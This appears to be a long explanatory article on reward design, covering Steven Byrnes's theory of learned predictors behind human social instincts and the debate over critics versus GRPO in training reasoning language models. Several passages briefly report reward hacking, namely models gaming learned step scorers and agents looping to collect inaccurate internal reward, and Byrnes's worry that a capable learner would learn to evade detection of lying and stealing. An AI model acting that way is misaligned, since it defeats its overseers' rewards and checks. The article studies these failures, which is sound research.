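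Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the part of the cortex that normally handles vision, and he doubted that such people lose the desire to be liked. Sutskever added an objection he considered stronger, that some children have half of their brain removed and the functions of the missing regions move to the remaining half. If functions can move, a fixed location in the brain can't explain how the genome builds in the desire.

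The surgery is weaker evidence than he suggested, because most regions have a counterpart in the other hemisphere, and an address marked in both would survive the loss of one. Steven Byrnes makes a better objection in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which is that an address is too coarse. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, or that Fang does. Both messages involve the same kinds of information and presumably the same regions, yet they may cause very different feelings. The reward has to depend on which learned pattern is active, and no gene can specify that pattern in advance. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, because something has to connect the brain's unlabelled learned concepts to its inborn reactions.

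### The word "spider"

Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. He started working on this problem in 2019, and the third version of his preprint on it appeared in May 2026. Adam Marblestone runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind. He presented the theory as an answer to Sutskever in another interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

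Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which change little during life and produce reflexes and primary rewards.

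The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. One of its parts, the superior colliculus, receives signals from the eyes and responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. If something small and dark skitters towards you, a circuit in the superior colliculus detects the pattern, you flinch, and you receive a negative reward. The circuit may wrongly respond to a centipede or fail to respond to a motionless venomous spider.

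The next part is a predictor in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor. It takes its inputs from the whole world model and learns to anticipate the flinch. The method is supervised learning, with the flinch as the label. If y is 1 when a flinch occurs and 0 otherwise, and p is the predictor's output, each concept active at that moment has its weight w adjusted by

w ← w + α(y − p)

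Let p be the sum of the active weights, with α = 0.5 and all weights starting at 0. You meet a spider in the cellar, and the weights for "spider" and "cellar" both rise to 0.5. On your next visit to the cellar there is no spider, so "cellar" drops to 0.25. Then you meet a spider in the garden, and "spider" rises to 0.75. The predictor is starting to distinguish spiders from the places where they appeared.

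Now somebody says there is a spider on your back. You see nothing and the crude detector does not fire, but the word activates the concept "spider" in your world model, and the predictor outputs 0.75. The steering subsystem is in what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode" and responds to that output much as it would to the detector's signal, so you shudder and receive a negative reward.

The genome had to specify only a crude detector, a reaction, and a predictor with broad inputs whose output returns to the circuit that trained it. Marblestone expects the brain to have a predictor for every important variable in the steering subsystem, including whether you are about to taste salt, whether you should laugh, and whether you are talking to a friend. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he reports Byrnes's estimate that there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

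### Learning inside the reward function

An ordinary value estimate can also generalise from seeing a spider to hearing about one, but Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025) that the effect wouldn't last. Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and you know there is one behind the sofa. Your value estimate for the evening might start at −0.6, because the situation resembles others that went badly. If the reward function responds only to visible spiders, you get a reward of 0 while the spider stays hidden, and temporal-difference learning moves the estimate back up. You soon stop minding the spider unless it sometimes comes out. In Byrnes's version of the example, you could avoid the negative reward by closing your eyes.

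If the reward function contains a predictor, each thought of the spider produces an actual negative reward. The value estimate learns to match that reward, so it stays negative. Byrnes describes this as generalisation upstream of the reward, rather than downstream in the value estimates.

The output of such a predictor doesn't fit easily into the old division between primary rewards and secondary reinforcers. A person learns which concepts trigger it, so it isn't fixed at birth. But it acts as a reward, and value estimates adjust to it. If Byrnes is right, part of the human reward function is learned, and evolution fixed only the procedure for learning that part.

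Most mentions of spiders occur when no spider is present. Each one should train the predictor to treat the word as harmless, and after a few conversations it should stop responding to the word. Byrnes gives two reasons why this might not happen. The first is that the predictor can produce its own training label. If its output of 0.75 causes a shudder of the same strength, and the shudder is the label, then the error y − p is zero and the predictor doesn't change.

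His other reason is that the brain switches learning off at the right times. He proposes that a vision-based predictor updates only while the person is attending to what they are seeing. When the detector fires, it also forces attention onto the spider, so someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift learns to shudder at spiders and not at Taylor Swift. If they later daydream about spiders, the predictor still produces an output, but its weights don't change.

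People lose phobias through repeated safe contact with what they fear, but either mechanism alone would make fears nearly permanent. Byrnes sketches a possible answer in an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), which describes how a child might get used to a stranger. The brainstem's adult detector makes the child afraid at first. As the stranger stays and plays without doing harm, another brainstem circuit eventually ends the fear, and the predictors learn from the new, relaxed state.

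That explains the case of a stranger in the room, but not why imagination can also weaken a fear. In 2018, Marianne Reddan, Tor Wager and Daniela Schiller taught volunteers to expect an electric shock after a certain sound. Some volunteers then heard the sound repeatedly without a shock, while others only imagined hearing it. Imagining the sound reduced their later reaction about as well as hearing it did. If predictors never updated during imagination, imagining the sound should have had little effect. Byrnes could reply that only some predictors stop updating during imagination, or that learning slows without stopping, but he would then need to specify which predictors stop or how much learning slows.

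### Sympathy and approval

Social feelings need an extra step because the steering subsystem must register what another person feels. Byrnes again begins with crude detectors, here for human faces, voices, movement and touch. Together they switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A predictor learns to anticipate that signal, so the signal can also come on when the person is absent.

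He then reuses predictors that people need for themselves. Suppose one of them has learned from your own body which patterns in the cortex go with being stressed. When you look at Zoe, the person signal makes your brain ignore your own body for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the rest of your thought about Zoe. If she looks tense, the stress predictor responds, and because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem can use the response as information about her. The predictor doesn't learn at that moment, so it doesn't come to ignore Zoe's expression just because your own body is calm.

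Two more quantities turn this reading into a reward. One is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the other measures how much seems to be at stake with this person. Byrnes gives no equation, but the simplest version would be

reward = friendship × stakes × (the other person's apparent pleasure)

Suppose a friend's displeasure counts as −0.5 and friendship counts as 1. If the stakes are 1, your reward is −0.5. If she is also your boss and the stakes are 2, your reward is −1. For an enemy, friendship is −1, so the same displeasure becomes rewarding. Byrnes calls the friendly case Sympathy Reward, and the hostile case corresponds to spite.

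He argues that the same circuit produces the desire for approval, which he calls Approval Reward. The circuit responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with you or says hello. The other person is almost always thinking about you then, so the pleasure or displeasure you detect is often about you. After many such moments, you come to want people to feel pleased *with you*. The steering subsystem can produce this desire without representing respect, because it only has to react at the right times.

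This ingenious idea would explain why people can care a lot about approval and rather little about other people's happiness. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to seek approval. Byrnes predicts that people whose arousal is generally low, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, though he says he hasn't checked this.

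He supports this part mostly with everyday experience. He used to think that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them, and now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. His nine-year-old, for example, constantly tries to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a visiting four-year-old, which fits both versions of the theory.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

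In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does or the state of the outside world. The reward for winning at chess is behaviorist, and so is nearly every reward used to train AI systems. A curiosity bonus is an exception because it depends on what the agent can already predict. Byrnes thinks human social rewards are also exceptions because they depend on patterns in a person's world model.

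He illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which the all-powerful Omega offers him a button. Pressing it would get his spouse a bubble tea but destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away to ever affect him. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever know. The thought of the aliens would immediately bring him a negative reward, whereas a behaviorist reward function could not take the aliens into account.

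Byrnes worries about AI for the same reason. A designer may intend to penalise lying and stealing, but a behaviorist reward can penalise only the lies and thefts that somebody detects. He expects a sufficiently capable learner to end up avoiding detection instead of the acts themselves. His argument mainly concerns future systems that learn as he believes brains do, and it assumes that detection will always miss some cases.

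Approval Reward can also make people enjoy behaving well before anyone notices. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can put on a pair, imagine their reaction, and feel pride immediately. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does something like this thousands of times a day. This pride rewards what you are doing now, unlike a desire to impress a friend tomorrow, which calls for planning and perhaps deception.

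A reward that responds to thoughts has a weakness, because an agent can change its reward by changing what it thinks about. People can imagine approval they haven't earned and enjoy it. They can also avoid the pain of sympathy by not thinking about the person who is suffering, which Byrnes mentions as a possible result of compassion fatigue. These tricks resemble the reset action in Metoyer's experiments, which relieved an agent's needs without progress on its task. The human reward function evidently puts some limit on them, but Byrnes's scheme doesn't yet explain what the limit is.

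When a reader suggested finding good social rewards by simulating groups of agents, Byrnes replied that theory has to come first. A search is useful only if its candidates include some good reward functions, and he doesn't think anyone can define such a set yet.

### Looking for the parts

Byrnes says he is very sure of the crude detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and much less sure of the specific circuits for sympathy and approval. The strength of the available evidence follows roughly the same order. Marblestone called the whole account "very speculative" in his conversation with Patel.

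Newborn babies seem to have a crude face detector. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues showed simple drawings to babies who were about nine minutes old and had had almost no time to learn what a face was. The babies turned further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled.

The case for inborn fear is weaker, at least in monkeys. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of toy snakes after watching videos of other monkeys reacting fearfully to them. Monkeys that watched videos edited to show the same reaction to flowers did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys seem to be born with a readiness to fear snakes, but learn the fear itself by watching other monkeys. Byrnes's scheme could accommodate this if the snake detector mainly directed attention, but a simpler version in which the detector itself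 causes the fear would be wrong for these monkeys.

Asterisk's article draws on research into the steering subsystem, including a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised circuits there. But these areas also regulate hormones, breathing and body temperature, and would need specialised cells for that even if they taught the cortex nothing.

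Catherine Dulac's laboratory found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that are active during isolation and drive the animal to seek company, and others that are active when it finds company. The mice needed touch to satisfy this drive. A desire for company can therefore rest on a fairly simple sensor, as Byrnes's account requires. But the experiment didn't test whether anything a mouse had learned could substitute for touch.

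Some of the best evidence for the learned predictor comes from studies of the human amygdala. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied a woman whose amygdala was damaged on both sides. A loud horn made her palms sweat normally. When a coloured slide repeatedly came before the horn, she could say which colour predicted it, but the colour never made her sweat. She still had the inborn reaction and the knowledge, but not the link that lets knowledge trigger the reaction. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told healthy volunteers that one coloured square meant they might receive a shock. No shock ever came, but the verbal warning alone was enough for the square to activate the amygdala and make the volunteers sweat, as in the example of the spider on your back.

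Both experiments involved fear, and neither shows that the predictor's output changes a reward signal that then trains other behaviour. An amygdala that produced only a bodily reaction and a learned value estimate would explain the results equally well.

### What chicks follow

Imprinting is a more complete example of a crude detector training a learned one. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees roughly 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is usually its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a simple detector marks whatever looks vaguely like a mother, and that a predictor learns the object's appearance from that signal. In his account, the predictor stops learning permanently after the critical period, and its output becomes a reward for staying close. He warns that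 he hasn't read the imprinting research in depth.

Experiments on domestic chicks fit the first half of this sketch well. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that chicks raised in the dark, with no chance to imprint, could still come to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box. The hen's head and neck seemed to attract them. Damage to one small area of the forebrain prevented chicks from learning to prefer a particular object, but left the general preference for hen-like things intact. The inborn detector and the learned recogniser are therefore separate, though these experiments don't show that the detector supplies the recogniser's labels. Chicks can also imprint on a plain box, so if a detector supplies the labels, it must accept almost anything conspicuous.

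The second half of the sketch fits the evidence less well. In 1967, E. A. Salzen and C. C. Meyer let chicks imprint on one coloured object and then housed them with another for several days. The chicks came to prefer the second object, although they had met it after the critical period. A predictor that had permanently stopped learning could not have changed like this. Learning may slow sharply after the first day or so without stopping.

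The theory would be much less plausible if researchers traced the outputs of the brainstem's face detector and found that they never reached a circuit controlling social rewards. Byrnes proposes this search and hopes that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain will make it easier. Another test would be to silence a social predictor in an animal. If the theory is right, the animal should still respond to a companion it can see or touch, but should no longer get any reward from signs that the companion is near. If it lost both responses or neither, the proposed division of labour would be wrong.

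The general scheme is harder to refute than any one circuit, because Byrnes can always add a detector or another rule for switching learning off. One of his arguments that brains read other people's feelings this way is that he can't think of another mechanism that would produce most social instincts. That is a reason to investigate the idea, but only weak evidence that it is true.

A model published in 2012 shows that the basic method can work, at least in a computer. According to Asterisk, Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave their system a built-in detector for events in which one thing moves another. The system used those events to learn what hands look like. Because people tend to look at what they are handling, it could then use hands to learn to tell where someone is looking. It learned a fairly abstract concept from a crude signal, though the concept didn't feed into a reward.

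### Approval as a secondary reinforcer

The rival explanation, that the desire for approval is learned, is much simpler. People give a baby food, warmth and relief from discomfort, and a smiling face usually appears shortly beforehand. Approval would then become a secondary reinforcer through ordinary temporal-difference learning. Harlow's experiments with monkeys showed that milk alone doesn't explain attachment, but this account can include contact and comfort among the primary rewards. Approval also brings friends, jobs and partners throughout life, so its learned value would be unlikely to fade.

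Byrnes gives several reasons to think the desire for admiration is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when they gain nothing obvious by it. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The desire also seems to exist in every culture. Its strength varies a good deal between people, as with pain and hunger, and some psychopaths seem to lack it almost entirely.

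None of these reasons rules out learning. Very young children have already had thousands of encounters in which good things happened when an adult was pleased. Admiration from prominent people is usually useful, and a value estimate that has generalised from those cases could easily overrate a secret admirer, since hardly anyone has enough secret admirers to correct it. Children in every culture grow up among other people, so a universal desire could come from that shared experience. The psychopaths are harder to explain this way if they grew up with much the same rewards as everyone else, but they may also learn differently.

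The two accounts differ on whether people would still want approval if it stopped leading to anything else. Nobody can test this on a child, and adults who stop seeking approval have usually done so for other reasons.

### After the caregiver leaves

Learned social values raise a related problem. If a child shares toys because a parent praises sharing, we would expect the child to stop once the parent is gone for good. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a simulation to show both the problem and a possible solution.

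The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and a green square whose position changed between episodes. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, but the environment gave none.

The agents learned with PPO. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and ordinary agents soon stopped going to the green square. They were right to stop, given their reward, because moving was still penalized and no longer brought anything.

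A second group of agents had an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. Their total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. When the caregiver left, the prediction took over as the reward, and these agents kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

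The agents could also learn new tasks from the internal reward alone. Those that had practised with one obstacle went on to learn grids with five. They did significantly better than agents whose policies the researchers had frozen at the end of the first phase, and did not differ significantly from agents that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward transfers to a new setting more easily than a policy, because predicting whether a step earns approval doesn't require planning the whole route. Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards had a similar advantage when the researchers reversed the agents' controls.

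In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder that only the agent could move blocked that player's path. Agents with the internal reward kept moving the boulder after the caregiver had gone, while ordinary agents stopped.

The method failed when the internal reward was inaccurate. The researchers trained some reward networks on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, agents with these networks collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. Some went round in loops, much as the agent on the bicycle had. With longer training, the network's error fell about tenfold each time the amount of feedback doubled. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner connect this with the length of childhood, arguing that a learner should stay with its caregiver until the benefit of more feedback no longer outweighs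 the drawbacks of staying.

An internalised reward is more durable than a secondary reinforcer because the network stops learning when the caregiver leaves. If the network had treated every later visit to the green square as unrewarded, it would have unlearned the reward, as the ordinary agents did. The internalised reward therefore depends on the same mechanism as Byrnes's predictors, which stop updating when no person is present. The simulation gave the agent P directly, but a child has to distinguish an absent parent from one who is present but unimpressed. A built-in detector for faces and voices could help.

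The simulation also assumes that the caregiver's approval is already rewarding. It shows how a taught goal can outlast the teacher, but not whether the desire for approval comes from a circuit like Byrnes's or from years of being fed and comforted. Both accounts could be partly right, since evolution could supply the desire for approval while each culture determines what earns it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner emphasise how much this varies, with some communities encouraging curiosity in children and others discouraging it.

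An internal reward can also preserve the wrong lesson, even when the network has plenty of data. A real parent would probably praise a child for moving the boulder before the other player reached the goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. It might keep moving them when nobody was waiting on the other side.

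## Value estimates in the training of language models

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated caregiver rewarded its agent within a few steps. A language model learning to solve mathematics problems usually gets no reward until it has finished its answer. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, learn mainly from this kind of reward. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. Every token before the end gets a reward of 0. At the end, a program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests if the problem is a programming one, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

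With γ = 1, the usual choice here, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. A critic could estimate this after every token, as a chess program's critic does after every move. Early training of language models from human feedback relied on PPO with a critic. But according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), developers of open models largely gave up critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (released in January 2025) without one.

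### Eight answers to one problem

DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), replaces the critic with a comparison. The model answers the same problem several times, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

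If the model answers a question eight times and is right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training applies each answer's figure to every token in that answer, using much the same clipped update as PPO.

As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, GRPO therefore cannot credit steps separately. If a wrong answer contains nine correct steps and one mistake, all ten get −0.58. As in chess, these errors in credit average out only over many attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per problem than PPO.

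If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. A critic could still provide a training signal for such a group. If its estimate of the chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after one step midway through an answer, the drop would discourage that step specifically.

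In GRPO, the mean reward of a group of responses to the same problem is a Monte Carlo estimate of the problem's value before the model has written anything. Researchers describe GRPO as critic-free, but it lacks value estimates only for positions partway through a response.

### Whether a critic can be accurate

One reason to drop the critic is that it is typically as large as the model being trained, which roughly doubles the memory needed. DeepSeek's researchers also doubted that a critic could be accurate. In the supplement to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, they argued that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer, because a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

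When Patel put this argument to him, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning." He said that such a value function might be difficult to learn, but he expected value functions to be useful and fully expected people to use them in future, if they weren't already. He gave the example of a model that explores an approach for a thousand steps and concludes that it is unpromising. A value function could discourage the decision to try that approach, long before the model has proposed a solution.

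Value estimates are still meaningful when a model can revise its work, but they are harder to learn. If a model usually corrects a certain kind of mistake, making that mistake lowers its chance of success only slightly, and a good critic's estimate would fall only slightly too. The critic therefore has to learn how well this particular model recovers from mistakes.

DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics task suggests a narrower problem, because PPO did clearly worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it with λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the weight of the final reward in a token's update shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between them. With λ = 0.95, the weight for a token 1,000 places before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. Updates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates, and any errors in those estimates directly affect the policy.

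Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues measured these errors in *VinePPO* (2024). They found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at identifying the best of several possible next steps in a solution. They replaced the critic with extra rollouts, in which the model continues a partial answer several times and the share of continuations that end correctly serves as the value estimate. These rollouts are easy to produce for text because a program can return to any point in an answer and have the model continue from there. On two sets of mathematics problems, this method beat PPO, in some cases with a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. The result is evidence that accurate value estimates help, although the paper is often cited as an argument against using critics.

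A year later, ByteDance researchers reported that a learned critic could work after all. With their method, VAPO (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 50 for their earlier critic-free method and 47 for DeepSeek's. They trained the critic before the policy started to change, and without this stage the score fell to 11. They also trained the critic on final results instead of its own later estimates, and raised λ for longer answers:

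λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

Here L is the length of the answer and α is a constant. The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, regardless of the answer's length. VAPO also included changes unrelated to the critic, so its ten-point lead doesn't measure the critic's contribution alone.

### Better critics

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is often too little computation. They cite theoretical work showing that some value functions need long chains of sequential steps, which a network of practical size probably can't carry out in a single pass. The critic may have to work through part of the problem to predict whether the model will solve it.

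They tested the idea by training critics of different sizes to predict how often one fixed model would succeed. Critics with 14 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than critics with 0.6 billion, and accuracy varied a lot between training runs. The researchers then trained critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew. In another test, both kinds of critic had to pick the best of several next steps:

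| Possible next steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

GPT-5, a far stronger model, did poorly as a critic when it was only prompted. Its mean squared error was 0.129, even when the prompt included the size and average success rate of the model it was judging, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with eight billion parameters. GPT-5 could presumably follow the mathematics, but value depends on the policy, and GPT-5 had no experience of where the model it was judging tends to fail.

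In full training runs, the reasoning critic reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary critic. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and each round of training used about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO. The gap between the reasoning critic and the other methods persisted across repeated runs with different seeds, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small relative to the extra resources required.

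In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) fixed simpler faults. They trained a model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, where a sound method should reach nearly 100%, but standard PPO collapsed. One fault was that the critic, which estimated a probability, gave values outside the range from 0 to 1. The maze critic made the same kind of error when it predicted positive returns although every reward was zero or negative. Restricting the estimates to the possible range made training much more stable.

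Another fault was hard to see from the usual statistics. When the critic's training target included its own earlier estimates, the critic appeared to predict the target almost perfectly while the policy's training remained unstable. A small temporal-difference error on a long task can mislead in the same way, because a critic's estimates can agree with each other without being accurate. Training the critic on final results removed this misleading fit and improved learning. With these and a few other changes, training with one answer per problem did as well as or better than a GRPO variant with 16 answers per problem, for the same total number of answers.

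Qi and colleagues also gave some critics the correct answer to the problem. This doesn't help the model cheat, because only the critic receives the answer and it is used only during training. Having the answer made the critic's task easier and sped up learning, though the model also began to overfit sooner on the small set of problems. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces further instability to the way training handles overlong answers and to differences in how noisy the returns are.

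### Long tasks and large batches

Critics have another advantage when a model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. Some attempts at a task finish much sooner than others, and GRPO can't use any of them until the slowest in the group has finished. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained on each attempt as it arrived, with one attempt per problem and a critic to evaluate it. They updated the critic twice for each update to the policy.

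Their method scored 74.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 29.8% on a benchmark of real software bugs. A version of GRPO with the same improved clipping scored 70.8% and 27.0%. When they replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards on the same problem, the BeyondAIME score fell to 55.3%, so the method's performance depended heavily on the critic. VAPO's recipe, without the new clipping, collapsed after about 90 steps in this setting, so a critic that works well in one training system can evidently fail in another.

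Hou and colleagues also tested a changing reward by rewarding a model for writing in one style and then switching the preferred style twice. The model with a critic recovered faster than one whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference. Learned value estimates can also lag behind a new reward, as they did in the corridor.

Z.ai used this approach to train GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the company had used GRPO for its earlier models. Tasks for the new model ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces. This made attempts hard to average, so the team switched to PPO with a critic.

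Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, meaning the number of answers that go into each update. Wei and colleagues varied it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They wanted to know how closely each method's update points in the direction that would most increase the true reward. They approximate this agreement as

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is perfect agreement, B is the batch size, ν is how noisy the method is, and c is the agreement it would reach with unlimited data. A critic usually lowers ν, but relying on its estimates also lowers c. Larger batches reduce the noise and leave c where it was.

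Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 answers per batch, PPO is better, with an agreement of 0.57 compared with 0.45 for GRPO. With 1,000 answers, GRPO is better, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for PPO. Their agreement is equal at about 433 answers per batch.

In most of the training runs, PPO's lead over GRPO shrank or disappeared as batches grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO had caught up with or overtaken every version by 1,024. When the models worked as agents in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO run matched the performance of a GRPO run with a batch four times as large, and the two took an estimated 91 and 342 hours of GPU time respectively. At the largest batch size, GRPO got the same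 result as PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

The critics in these runs had access to solutions or grading tests, an advantage GRPO can't use, and the terminal experiments had only one training run per setting. Still, the overall pattern supports Sutskever's view that training can work without a value function, but more slowly. In three of the 18 comparisons on simulated control tasks, however, PPO remained ahead of GRPO even at the largest batch, 65,536 attempts per update. All three involved a running robot and versions of PPO that relied only lightly on the critic's estimates.

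Bootstrapping seems to add little to this advantage. With λ = 1, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline to subtract from the final result. In the robot and pendulum tasks, this version scored almost the same as PPO that bootstrapped lightly, and GRPO most easily overtook PPO that bootstrapped heavily.

As of late 2026, the choice of whether to use a critic depends largely on how much compute each attempt takes. GRPO remains effective and takes little compute when answers are short and developers can sample thousands of them. Developers are returning to critics for long agent tasks, and sometimes for small models. *Limite 1B* (2026) used a critic to reduce variance in one training run of its one-billion-parameter model.

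### Scores for each step

Developers can also fill the gaps between rewards with a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of an answer. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When used to choose among many finished answers, it outperformed a model trained to judge only final results.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models for R1 and gave three reasons for not training on their scores. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned scorer learns to get high scores without reasoning well (reward hacking), so the scorer has to be retrained, which takes extra resources. They acknowledged that the scores can help rank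 finished answers.

A step score is a value estimate if it predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Many automatic labels are Monte Carlo value estimates, because they record how often a model's rollouts from a step reach the right answer. Human labels usually record whether the step is correct, which can be quite different. For example, restating the problem is correct but makes success no more likely, while an error that the model will soon notice barely reduces the chance of success. In January 2025, Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team found that scorers trained on rollout labels were worse at locating errors than scorers trained on judgements by humans or another language model. They attributed this partly to confusing a step's correctness with its chance of success.

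Even an accurate value estimate becomes a second reward if training adds up the scores for each step. Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to every sound step and a correct final answer earns 1. Ten sound steps earn 9 points and twenty earn 18, so the model gains more from padding its answer with ten extra steps than from being right. If training instead rewards the change in score from one step to the next, padding earns nothing. This method, called potential-based shaping, cannot change which answers are best as long as the score counts as zero once the answer is finished.

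Jie Cheng and colleagues tested a different remedy in *Stop Summation* (2025). When they trained models on the sum of step scores, training collapsed almost at once. They then valued an answer by its lowest remaining step score, so that extra steps could not raise its value. Step scores alone then matched the results of training on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. Their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, was also trained with checked final answers on a tenth of the problems. These checks helped stop the model from exploiting errors in the step scores.

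Shan and colleagues argue that a critic avoids this problem because it only supplies a baseline, which doesn't change what training maximises on average. That is strictly true when λ = 1. With λ below 1, the critic's estimates enter the advantages, so the policy can drift towards text that the critic overrates. But the critic keeps learning from final results, so text that keeps failing eventually loses its high estimate. A process reward model that stays fixed during training never gets this correction. It may also have learned its scores from a weaker model, which had a different chance of success after the same step.

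### Value signals inside language models

A critic is a separate network or extra output that people add for training, but a language model may also develop something similar by itself. Can Demircan and colleagues looked for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks as text, including one in which an agent moves around a grid to find a reward. The model saw a record of earlier choices and rewards and had to predict what came next. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about the task only from the prompt.

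The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, each active only occasionally. Although Llama had been trained only to predict text, some of its features closely followed the temporal-difference errors that a standard learning algorithm would have computed from the same record.

Such a match could be a coincidence, since many quantities rise after an unexpected reward. The researchers therefore switched off some of these features while the model worked. Llama's performance got worse, and features in later layers followed the algorithm's value estimates less closely. This is good evidence that the model used the signal to work out which actions were valuable in these tasks. It doesn't show that Llama found the rewards rewarding. They were numbers in a prompt, and the model might process them the same way when predicting a story character's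 choices.

Later studies looked at models solving problems themselves. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of reasoning models and found that it could tell whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the model once the classifier gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct reduced token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. The study didn't change the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show whether the model itself uses this information about correctness.

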